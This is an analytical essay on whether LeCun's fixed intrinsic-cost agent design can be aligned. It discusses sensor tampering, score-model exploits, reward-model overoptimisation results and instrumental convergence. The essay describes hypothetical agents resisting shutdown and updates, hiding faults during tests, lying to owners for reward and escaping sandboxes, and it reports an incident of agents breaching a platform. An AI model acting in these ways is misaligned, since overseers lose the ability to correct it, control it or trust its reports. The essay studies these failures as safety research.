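LeCun's agent applies its intrinsic cost to estimated and predicted states, so it resembles Hibbard's agent more than one that scores raw sensor readings. But LeCun's agent learns its representation of the state, and training might not teach it to distinguish heat from the sensor's reading of it.

Suppose a curtain falls over the sensor while the room is hot. If the perception module relies mainly on that sensor, it now estimates the heat as 0. The world model learns to predict the next estimate, so it learns that heat disappears when something covers the sensor. The memory stores a low cost for the covered state, and the critic trains on that cost. The next time the room is hot, the planner predicts a total cost of 1 for covering the sensor and 3 for cooling the room, so the robot covers the sensor. The intrinsic cost function is unchanged and still scores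 what the agent represents as heat, but the robot behaves as if it scored the sensor's readings.

More data from the same sensor might not correct the mistake, because two different world models could predict every reading correctly. One could represent covering the sensor as hiding the heat. The other could represent it as cooling the room, and uncovering it as heating the room back to the temperature it would otherwise have had. A second thermometer across the room would help, because it would still show heat after the robot covered the first.

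For a robot that scores readings, adding a second thermometer only increases the effort needed to tamper. Covering both takes an effort of 2, which is still less than the 3 needed to cool the room. With four thermometers, cooling the room takes less effort than covering them all. A robot that scores heat gains nothing by covering any number of thermometers, once it has learned from the second one that covering a sensor doesn't cool anything.

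In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies to this kind of worry by pointing out that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The reply is fair for random errors, but a planner searches for low predicted costs, so an error that gives a bad plan a low predicted cost steers the search toward that plan, as Jia and colleagues found with robot planners.

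No known training method guarantees that a learned state will represent a condition separately from the evidence for it. The problem is harder for LeCun's social terms than for heat, because no instrument can correct an estimate of joy the way a second thermometer can correct a temperature reading. If the robot's estimate of other people's joy depends mostly on smiles, the robot can lower its cost by getting people to smile, whether or not they are happy.

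## What a fixed cost can refer to

LeCun's intrinsic cost function is fixed, but its input is a representation of the world that the agent keeps relearning, so what the function measures can change.

### When the code changes

Suppose the robot vacuum's encoder turns its sensor readings into two numbers, z₁ and z₂. After early training, z₁ happens to follow heat and z₂ brightness, so an engineer builds in a cost of 2·z₁ to make the robot avoid heat. The encoder keeps training, and its encoding gradually rotates by 90 degrees, until z₁ follows brightness and z₂ follows heat with the sign reversed. The world model adapts and predicts as well as before, because a rotation leaves the distances between states unchanged. The cost is still 2·z₁, but the robot now avoids sunny rooms instead of the hot oven.

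If the encoder drifts so that its code z is changed by any rotation R, a linear cost w·z keeps its old values only if someone replaces the weights w with Rw. The designer can then hold constant either the weights or what they measure, but not both. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, encountered this problem in the discussion under his 2023 critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost takes learned variables as input, not pixels, and Byrnes asked how an immutable function could work on variables that learning keeps changing.

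Sometimes learning replaces the old categories. Suppose the vacuum's first model contains rooms, each clean or dirty, and its cost counts the dirty ones. A better model tracks the dust on every patch of floor and has no rooms, so the cost has nothing to count. Peter de Blanc called this an "ontological crisis" in a 2011 paper. He suggested finding a mapping from the new states to the old ones that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. Each new state then takes its value from the old states it maps to. But if two rooms behave identically, this method can't determine which of them used to be the nursery, because either answer fits the predictions equally well.

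John Wentworth's "pointers problem" (2020) concerns a similar mismatch between a person's model of the world and a machine's. People care about things in their own models, as Hibbard does about his dogs, but a machine's model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. For example, an owner who believes there is a ghost in the attic might want the vacuum not to disturb it, but the vacuum's model may not include ghosts.

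A designer can keep a cost referring to the same thing by computing it from raw sensor data, freezing a trained classifier, or continually retraining the link between the cost and the agent's representation.

### Reading raw sensors

A heat sensor's signal doesn't depend on what the encoder learns, so a cost computed directly from that signal can't drift as the encoder changes. LeCun's cost terms for heat, electrical danger and low charge could all work this way.

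A planner also needs the cost of future states, which sensors cannot measure. The agent therefore needs a learned component that predicts the sensor reading for each predicted state. This component can adapt when the agent's encoding of states changes, because every real reading corrects it.

The drawback is a narrow range of concerns. A cost on the sound of cries, for example, would respond to crying on television but not to someone who suffers quietly.

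### Freezing a trained classifier

LeCun's social drives need a cost that refers to something broader, but he describes these drives in only a few phrases. Byrnes tried to work out how they might be built, and he presents the result as a guess at what LeCun had in mind. Byrnes also thinks that hunger, pain and curiosity would push an agent to seek power.

In this reconstruction, engineers record video and sound while the robot does whatever it does early on, perhaps flailing at random. People then rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions:

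- whether the robot is interacting with humans
- whether nearby humans are experiencing joy
- whether the robot is in the company of humans
- whether a human is praising it
- whether a human is in pain

A weighted average combines the ratings, with a negative weight on pain. A deep neural network learns to predict the average for any frame. The engineers then freeze this network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

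Byrnes asks what would happen if the robot strapped people into beds and gave them endless morphine and heroin. The delirious patients might praise the robot and thank it for keeping the drip on. The score model could then give top marks for interaction, joy, company and praise, and the lowest mark for pain. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that the robot wouldn't pursue this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would, since a person can know that heroin feels good and still not seek it.

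Even a perfect judge might give the same marks as the network on these five questions, because none of them is about consent or health. Better questions would help with that, but Byrnes's two further problems would remain, because both arise when a trained network is applied to cases unlike its training data.

The first possible referent is in the score model. A robot that likes seeing happy people might find that films of happy people also score well, and start making its own. While editing, it might discover that certain odd textures raise the score greatly. It would then have found an input that its score model rates wrongly, and learning can't correct the error because the model is frozen.

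The second problem is in the critic, which has learned only from past costs. An agent that can invent new technology can make plans unlike anything in its past. The critic will overrate some of these plans, and the planner's search tends to select those. Byrnes therefore calls both problems adversarial.

Byrnes thinks that having the score model read the learned state instead of video might ease the first problem, but it would make labelling harder. If someone feels physically well but is in mental distress, the right label could depend on which aspect the robot's state represents. The encoder would also have to be frozen, or its output would drift away from what the frozen score model was trained to read. V-JEPA 2-AC's frozen encoder prevents this drift, but a robot built that way can never learn a distinction its encoder discards.

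Byrnes mentions two possible remedies. If researchers could interpret the trained critic, they might connect its judgements directly to what the designers intended, without needing a perfect intrinsic cost. A penalty on unfamiliar plans might also keep the agent to plans it can score reliably, but the obvious versions would stop it from learning and inventing.

### Leventov's changes to the architecture

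Roman Leventov's reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), mainly adds an "Altruism Controller", a module that records how much the social and self-serving terms usually contribute to the cost of a plan. The balance depends on the situation: saving power may matter most when a robot chooses how to move its arm, while people's happiness should usually matter most when it plans its day. When self-serving terms dominate a plan to an unusual degree, the controller makes the agent think again at a higher level, or has the configurator adjust the module that proposes actions.

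The controller might detect a robot that neglects people to charge its battery. It would probably miss the heroin case, because the social terms dominate in that case, so a plan that exploits errors in the score model looks unusually altruistic.

Leventov's second change addresses this better. He would add many components to the critic, each trained to judge whether a plan shows sound reasoning in a discipline such as ethics, psychology or game theory. A bad plan would then get through only if several components misjudged it at once. He also considers giving the agent data from brain implants so it could detect unhappiness more directly, but he suspects this access could do more harm than good.

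Leventov acknowledges that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. He also notes that people disagree about the disciplines, and he isn't sure that a network could learn them by imitation. Byrnes answered that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. This is a serious objection to the design, though it applies almost as well to LeCun's original social terms.

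### How optimisation finds the errors

Language-model research offers a good test of frozen scores. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when another model optimises against such a score. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, so they could compute the "true" score of any answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

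They then froze each proxy and optimised against it, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n closely resembles a planner choosing among candidate plans. With both methods the true score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. For best-of-n, the true gain followed

R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

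where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone by d = α/β. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Gao and colleagues blame the decline mainly on answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

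Adding labels raises the achievable true score only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true score that any amount of selection produced. This peak score grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%, and doubling it from there would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. Growth in proportion to log M fitted some of the results almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

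The failures can also be cruder than a gradual decline. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model on competition mathematics using only the scores of a frozen model that judges each step of a solution. With one judge, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. When the researchers reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics, much of the reward disappeared, and they attributed 43% of the gain to style. With another judge, which looks for the first wrong step, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to stop after announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, so its output contained no mathematics and therefore no wrong step.

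An error in the score matters only if the optimiser can exploit it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting the best answer does no harm. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared training the same starting model against an exact checker and against degraded ones. After 150 training steps against the exact checker, the true score rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Against one degraded checker, the true score fell to 0.667, while the checker's score was 0.940. The model had learned to cite more features in its explanations, which that checker rewarded too highly.

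Designers can make a score harder to exploit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models on inputs designed to fool them. Language models trained with these reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and another language model, acting as judge, preferred their answers. That judge is also a trained scorer, so the comparison doesn't show that the exploits are gone.

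A planner like LeCun's can also exploit errors in its world model, a problem separate from the two Byrnes raises. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, studied this in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025). Like V-JEPA 2-AC, their planner scored plans by predicted distance to a goal state, using a frozen encoder, so neither the cost nor the encoding could drift. They ran each plan in a simulator and measured how much farther from the goal it ended than the world model had predicted. In a simple maze, planning by gradient descent steadily lowered the predicted distance but not the real one. The sampling-based cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between the two.

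Agrawal and colleagues tried two fixes. In the first, they ran the planner's own plans in the simulator and added the true outcomes to the training data. In the second, adversarial training, they made small changes to states and actions in the directions that most increased the world model's error, then trained the model to predict well despite those changes. The table gives success rates on three simulated tasks.

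| Planner | World model | Block pushing | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Standard | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Gradient descent | With simulator data | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Gradient descent | With adversarial training | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Cross-entropy method | Standard | 92% | 92% | 82% |

Extra data helped only in the maze, but adversarial training helped in all three tasks, apparently because it removed many of the false minima where the gradient planner got stuck. LeCun's preferred search method therefore seems workable, but only with a world model trained to withstand it. Jia and colleagues' results showed that the cross-entropy method isn't safe in general either.

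The failures in these experiments are mild. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an advanced agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured suggests a similar policy on a small scale, stopping optimisation before the peak.

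### Retraining the link

If the frozen score goes wrong on new cases, the designer can collect labels for those cases and retrain it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, a language model produced new answers, a larger reward model labelled them in place of people, and a new proxy was trained on the labels. Heavy optimisation drove the true score below zero after one round, but after four rounds the same optimisation left it positive when the language model restarted from its original version each time. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every method still over-optimised slightly.

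Keeping all the old labels worked best. Starting each round from the previous round's language model was risky, because a model that had already learned to exploit the score was hard to repair. A household robot that learned continuously would carry the same risk, unless its owner was willing to reset it.

Wolf and colleagues also combined the proxies from different rounds, which gives a rough test of Leventov's idea of using several judges. Their results suggest that several judges may help if each is good enough. With proxies of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores gave no significant gain over using the latest proxy alone. With 160 million, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest one came close to the best method by the fourth round.

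Once the cost is retrained, it is no longer fixed. Whoever supplies the new labels decides what the agent avoids, which LeCun wanted to rule out when he barred outside modification. In the discussion under Byrnes's critique, Leventov replied that immutability is a matter of degree, and that a "fixed" module can be one that learns very slowly, through updates that engineers review. He would also slow the world model's learning so that people and monitoring tools could keep up with it, and suggested that its most abstract levels might have to stay nearly constant for five years at a time. That would limit drift but give up much of the learning that LeCun's design is meant to allow.

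### How innate circuits attach to learned concepts

Animals face the same problem. Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death. The cortex probably starts out random and learns its concepts, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent death, just as a programmer can't say in advance where a network will store "tree". Genes can specify connections to the senses, because retinal cells are in predictable places, so they could wire up a crude detector for cute faces. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Clark Barrett, however, think evolution supplies some concepts ready-made.

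An inherited circuit might be able to connect to people's concepts if those concepts form in similar places from one brain to another. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would not connect to it. If people cared about one another because of that circuit, people born blind should lack such concern.

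One commenter objected that evolution had built circuits for fear and bodily regulation long before the cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from those circuits, so its concepts become tied to them as they form. Just thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off the old fear response. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the genome gains access to abstract concepts in this way. The objection doesn't require such access, because genes could shape what a concept does without specifying where it is in the brain, as long as learning connects the concept to the older circuits.

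Chicks show that this can work. A newly hatched chick approaches conspicuous moving objects, and within a few days it learns to recognise one of them and follow it. The object is usually its mother, though Konrad Lorenz got goslings to follow him instead. In 1984 Gabriel Horn and Brian McCabe reported that damage to a small part of the forebrain severely weakened chicks' learned preference for a red box, but had much less effect on chicks trained with a stuffed hen. This suggests that chicks also have an unlearned attraction to hen-like shapes. The genes need only supply a crude attraction and a period for learning, without specifying what this particular hen looks like or which neurons will recognise her.

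Imprinting amounts to training a classifier with a built-in teacher and then more or less freezing it. It works because the first large moving thing a chick sees is nearly always its mother, and she keeps looking much the same. A robot vacuum could learn what its dock looks like in the same way, using the current at its charging contacts as the teacher during its first week. If the owner later bought a dock that looked different, the robot would keep searching for the old one.

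In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes proposes a more flexible arrangement for people. Inherited circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus respond to simple patterns such as skittering movement, so they react to centipedes as well as spiders and miss spiders that keep still. When a circuit fires, it causes a jolt of arousal, and a separate system learns which activity in the cortex predicts the jolt. After a few encounters, the learned concept of a spider can trigger the reaction by itself, so a person may flinch on hearing that there is a spider behind them.

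The learning has to happen at the right time. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, simple association would link the fear to the singer. Byrnes suggests that the inherited circuit prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, and that this kind of learning switches off when a person is only imagining or remembering something.

Social feelings are harder, because no sense organ detects what someone else feels. Byrnes thinks inherited detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking signal that another person is present, and that this signal briefly turns attention away from the observer's own body. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment is likely to be its guess about the other person's feeling, and the older circuits can treat it as such. He argues that one circuit built on this signal produces both compassion towards people one likes and spite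 towards people one hates, so copying it into a robot would not guarantee kindness.

Byrnes is very confident about the crude detectors and the learning system, fairly confident about attention and reading other people's feelings, and much less sure about the particular social drives. He suggests researchers could look for the "other person" signal by tracing where the brainstem's face detector sends its output.

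On this account, the inherited circuits never have to decode the cortex's changing code. If the code for "spider" changes, the link is retrained the next time the animal meets a real spider. LeCun's critic learns from the intrinsic cost in a similar way, so his agent could work like this if the intrinsic cost had its own fixed pathway from the sensors. But a planner has to score imagined states, which sensors can't detect, so the trained critic would have to supply those scores. The agent's choice between two plans would then depend on how well the critic had learned from the fixed cost what to avoid.

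## Whether fixing the cost makes an agent safe

An intrinsic cost could measure exactly what its designer intended and still produce a dangerous agent. LeCun thinks the right objectives would make agents safe. He has argued this in talks, interviews and online debates since at least 2019, though he hasn't always wanted those objectives fixed.

### LeCun's case

His argument has five premises.

1. The agent does only what its cost implies. In a February 2026 post, which *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces, LeCun wrote that AI systems should be able to "do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them".
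2. People write the cost. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture, compares this work to making laws, which societies have done for a long time.
3. The cost can't drift, because the 2022 paper closes it to both learning and outside modification.
4. Guardrail terms apply to every plan. The planner adds them at each predicted step and at each level of a planning hierarchy, so they cover the route as well as the goal.
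5. Engineers find the remaining faults by testing agents in sandboxes, or isolated environments, and correct them in later versions. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019), a record of a Facebook exchange, LeCun pointed out that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*.

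In the February post, LeCun was replying to Yoshua Bengio, who had argued that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could give them dangerous drives. LeCun answered that a system needs an objective to do anything useful. He considers language models unsafe because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text.

### Obedient agents

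In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that badly designed sandboxes had let them out. If he is right, the agents obeyed and still did harm, because nothing in their task ruled it out. LeCun would presumably add a guardrail against entering other people's systems. But someone would have to think of that guardrail before an agent found a way in, so safety would still depend on whoever writes the cost, even if the agent obeyed perfectly.

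LeCun has more trust than his critics in the people who would design an agent's cost function. In a 2019 debate, he said that anything threatening humanity's existence would have to be designed to do so. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody designed the corporation to endanger humanity, but fossil-fuel companies pursued profit, foresaw global warming decades in advance and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. LeCun's comparison between designing objectives and making laws also gives little support to fixed objectives, because legislatures amend laws when people find loopholes.

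### Guardrails

Hinton wants to give machines something like a mother's care for her child because he expects attempts to keep them subservient to fail. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun responded in an August 2025 LinkedIn post with a list of guardrails. They include empathy and subservience to humans, along with simple rules such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own idea, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, although he considers submission to humans one of two essential guardrails.

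The knife rule is fairly easy to turn into a cost. An engineer might multiply the speed of the arm by the number of people within reach, and triple the result if the robot is holding a knife. The robot still has to recognise people and knives, but tests can measure how well it does so. The formula ignores other hazards, such as a pan of boiling oil. The engineer can add hot liquids, but then has to add each new hazard after it causes an accident. Richard Mallah, another participant in the 2019 debate, objected that there are too many such caveats to add explicitly. He also thought companies had strong incentives to sell AI before making it safe enough.

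Cost terms for empathy and subservience could cover the cases that nobody lists, but they are much harder to write. A designer would probably have to use a frozen classifier, whose errors a planner can exploit. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), an earlier version of the lecture given at MIT, proposes guardrails against false or toxic answers for chatbots, and these would probably need such a classifier too.

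LeCun's MIT slides claim that minimising these costs "gives guarantees". Minimising them guarantees at most that the chosen plan has the lowest predicted cost, and only if the search finds the best plan. The MIT slides conclude that guardrails can make agents safe, and the Harvard slides strengthen this to "safe by construction". Yet both sets of slides list learning cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models as unsolved problems. Until someone solves them, an agent could satisfy every guardrail in its predictions and still violate one when it acts.

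A planner also needs a rule for handling unlikely violations. If it uses average costs, it will accept a small enough risk of injury to reduce other costs slightly, as in the earlier fire-risk example. LeCun's slides also allow planning for the worst case. A robot carrying a knife would then avoid injuring anyone with it, but it might not move whenever someone was in the kitchen.

### Hunger, pain and curiosity

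Some of the drives LeCun wants to build in could work against the guardrails. Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity would each give a capable agent a reason to gain control over its situation. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek the same means, such as energy, survival and power.

An agent that avoids a low battery may realise that people might one day refuse to charge it. It could flatter them into charging it or, to avoid depending on them, arrange to charge itself without their permission. An agent that avoids pain has similar reasons to seek control, because people might hurt it or fail to protect it. A curious agent might expect people to run out of interesting things for it to do, and want the freedom to find its own.

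Removing these three drives wouldn't solve the problem. Byrnes thinks an agent may need curiosity to work at all, and many useful goals give it the same reasons to seek control. An agent whose only goal is to design a better solar cell still needs electricity and equipment, and it can't finish the design if someone shuts it down.

Byrnes argues that treating these agents well would not be enough to make them safe. People feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be good colleagues, but most people also have other motives, such as kindness, friendship and a wish to follow norms. Sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, but treating them kindly doesn't make them kind. They may cooperate to win someone's trust, then betray that person when circumstances change.

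### The coffee and the off switch

Suppose the robot vacuum's cost function counts a shutdown as 10, because the house would stay dirty and the battery might run down. The robot predicts a 30% chance that its owner will switch it off, and it could jam the switch for an effort of 1. Leaving the switch alone has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the robot jams it. More generally, if a shutdown costs V and has probability p, and preventing it costs c, the robot prevents it whenever

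p × V > c

Good treatment lowers p, the robot's predicted chance of a shutdown. If p is only 5%, leaving the switch alone has an expected cost of 0.5, so the robot doesn't jam it. But once p rises above 10%, jamming becomes worthwhile again. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone only while it thinks its owner is unlikely to use it.

Russell gave a starker example in the 2019 debate. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot presses the button however small the risk of being switched off, even though it has no built-in drive to survive or dominate. Pressing the button has no cost in this example (c = 0).

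The debate had begun with an article in which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. Zador replied to Russell that killing people would be risky, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves, which in effect means that c is large. LeCun replied that designers would add safeguard terms, just as carmakers fit brakes, which also raises c. Neither reply refutes the inequality. Alex Turner makes a similar criticism in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, arguing that the participants should have debated how likely seeking power is to be optimal, given the environment and their beliefs about the agent's objective.

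A safeguard can raise the cost of one way of avoiding shutdown without affecting others. If the designer adds a penalty of 5 for touching the switch, jamming it costs 6 and the robot leaves it alone. But hiding under the bed may still cost only 1. Penalising everything that makes a shutdown less likely would also penalise cleaning the house well, because a satisfied owner has less reason to switch the robot off.

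LeCun also argued that a robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This argument holds for a task with a clear end, since V then falls to 0, but not for hunger, which returns as long as the robot runs. LeCun had told the BBC that robots would not have human drives such as hunger and self-preservation, but his 2022 design includes hunger.

He also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, citing the lack of any urge to dominate in non-social animals such as orangutans. But in a planner that adds up costs, an instrumental goal matters exactly as much as it lowers the total. Jamming the switch lowers the vacuum's total cost by 2, which counts the same as a reduction of 2 in its heat cost. Orangutans may show no urge to dominate because they have little to gain from it.

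LeCun's last two arguments were that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a specialised machine could defeat a rogue one with similar computing resources. Both are about stopping an unsafe agent, so they don't support the claim that an agent's cost function makes it safe.

Instrumental convergence also applies to an agent that plans to maximise an external reward, which has the same reasons as one with a fixed cost to protect its battery and keep people from switching it off. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's version of the argument, in which an AI pursuing whatever goal people give it derives subgoals that make it want to get rid of people.

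### An agent that avoids repair

The most direct objection to fixing the cost is that it prevents correction. LeCun himself made a strong case for correction in the 2019 debate. He said that designers would have to be rather incompetent not to include a way to add new terms to an objective, and that AI would be easier to control than people because engineers could modify its intrinsic objective directly. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks, and later time spent in the app, after seeing bad side effects. Russell took the same example as proof that capable designers put wrong objectives into powerful systems. The example supports both arguments but not the use of an objective that nobody can change.

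The 2022 paper, by contrast, closes the intrinsic cost to outside modification. One way to reconcile the two positions is to block some sources of change but not others. Preventing drift only requires that the agent's own learning cannot change the cost. Accepting only signed updates, as phones do, would also keep intruders out while letting the manufacturer make repairs. LeCun's comparison with aircraft requires something like this, because otherwise the owner would have to replace the robot whenever someone found a fault in its cost.

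The agent may resist such an update. Suppose the vacuum's cost is the number of dirty rooms each day. The manufacturer learns that the vacuum wakes babies and recalls it for an update that will keep it out of nurseries. Under the vacuum's present cost, the update would add one dirty room a day, or 30 over a month. Hiding from the courier takes an effort of 2, so the vacuum hides. Its cost gives no weight to the baby's sleep, which is the fault the update would fix.

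Whether LeCun's planner would hide from an update depends on what it predicts. It searches over its own future actions as though it will still choose them after the update. It would then have no reason to hide, like the agent in Everitt and colleagues' diamond example that plans as if its function will never change. But a world model that learns from experience might learn to predict that vacuums stop cleaning nurseries after they come back from the manufacturer, which could give the planner a reason to hide. A shutdown is easier to predict, because a robot that is off stays still whatever it had planned.

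If the cost were completely unmodifiable, the agent would have no updates to avoid. However, the owner of a faulty robot could then only switch it off or replace it, and the robot may have a reason to prevent either.

### Learning from crashes

Aircraft became safer partly because investigators could study each failure. Unlike an aircraft, an agent may have a reason to hide its faults. If it expects engineers to replace it for misbehaving in a test, it has an incentive to behave well until the test ends.

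Testing also depends on sandboxes that work. LeCun says that the sandboxes in the recent incidents were leaky and that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. He may be right that better engineering would prevent such escapes, but his plan for finding faults in a cost function relies on secure sandboxes, and a leading company failed to provide one in 2026.

Bengio worried in 2019 that more capable agents would be better at exploiting gaps in their objectives, would do more damage and would leave people less time to react. In Seoul, LeCun said that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a machine with the power to rule humanity couldn't suddenly appear.

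Even if progress is gradual, Byrnes fears that researchers will discover how to build powerful agents, and perhaps publish the method, before they know how to write a cost that makes those agents care about people. He compares this to engineering a new intelligent species and leaving its attitude to humans for later. He would halt the rest of the research programme until someone works out how to write such a cost.

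LeCun's approach seems right for a robot vacuum, because the vacuum's mistakes are small and a person can free it if it gets stuck. The approach is less convincing for an agent that could escape its tests or do irreversible damage the first time it fails.

### Uncertainty about the objective

Russell's alternative is to build agents that don't know exactly what their objective is, because he sees no hope of working out the right values in advance and installing them in a machine. Such an agent should learn what people want and leave alone the parts of the world whose value to people is unclear.

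*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) studies whether a robot will let its owner switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner, and only the owner knows which. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner decide.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average value |
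|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Deferring is worth 5 because the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch working. If the robot already knew the value of the action, it would gain nothing from deferring. An agent with a fixed and known cost thinks it already knows that value.

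The result is weaker when the owner makes mistakes. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good and e the probability that the owner makes the wrong decision. Deferring is then worth

10·p·(1 − e) − 10·(1 − p)·e = 10·(p − e)

and acting at once is worth 10·(2p − 1). Deferring is better than acting only while p is below 1 − e. If the owner is wrong 10% of the time and the robot is 95% sure, deferring is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9, so the robot has a reason to bypass the switch. Its willingness to defer may therefore fade as it learns. A delay while the owner decides would also make deferring less attractive.

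Overruling a less reliable owner would be reasonable if the robot's confidence were justified. But Ryan Carey pointed out in 2017 that a programming error in the robot's model of people's values can remove its incentive to accept a shutdown. For example, if the robot never considers that its owner might care about noise, it may become very confident in an objective that ignores noise. The owner also has to understand the proposed action, which is difficult when the robot knows far more about it.

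Russell's criticism applies to objectives that are both fixed and known. A fixed cost can still leave the robot uncertain if the cost depends on the owner's wishes and the robot has to estimate them, as with the unobserved objective that Everitt and colleagues discuss. The function would never change, but the robot would have a reason to listen to its owner, as long as its learned state represented those wishes correctly.

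### Rewards that users can adjust

David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed almost the opposite of a fixed cost in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards grounded in measurable effects on the world instead of people's prior judgements of what an agent should do. The reward might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or come from exam results for someone learning Spanish. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. If an agent began making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton don't claim that this would guarantee perfect alignment.

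Byrnes replied in April 2025 with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, whose title echoes his critique of LeCun. He argues that such agents would by default be callously indifferent to people, and would deceive them when it benefited the agents. Developers usually deal with a misbehaving agent by changing its reward and retraining it. Byrnes expects this to fail eventually, because a capable agent could hide its behaviour or prevent the change.

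Suppose a robot's reward is its owner's satisfaction minus the robot's effort. The owner's satisfaction is 8 if they believe the spare room is clean and 0 if they find it dirty. Cleaning the room takes an effort of 3, so the robot's reward is 5. Falsely claiming to have cleaned it takes an effort of 1, so if the owner checks with probability q, the average reward for lying is 8·(1 − q) − 1. Lying therefore earns more reward than cleaning whenever the owner checks less than a quarter of the time. A fixed cost on dirt wouldn't create this incentive, but LeCun's built-in reward for praise could.

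The two proposals avoid different problems:

| Problem | Fixed intrinsic cost | Reward that users adjust |
|---|---|---|
| The objective omits something important | The fault lasts until someone replaces the agent | Users can correct it, if they notice in time |
| The objective drifts | Fixity prevents changes to the function, but its learned inputs can still drift | Feedback can shift it in unwanted directions |
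| The agent gains by influencing people's judgements | Possible through social terms and the critic | Possible whenever feedback affects the reward |
| The agent gains by securing energy and control | Yes | Yes |

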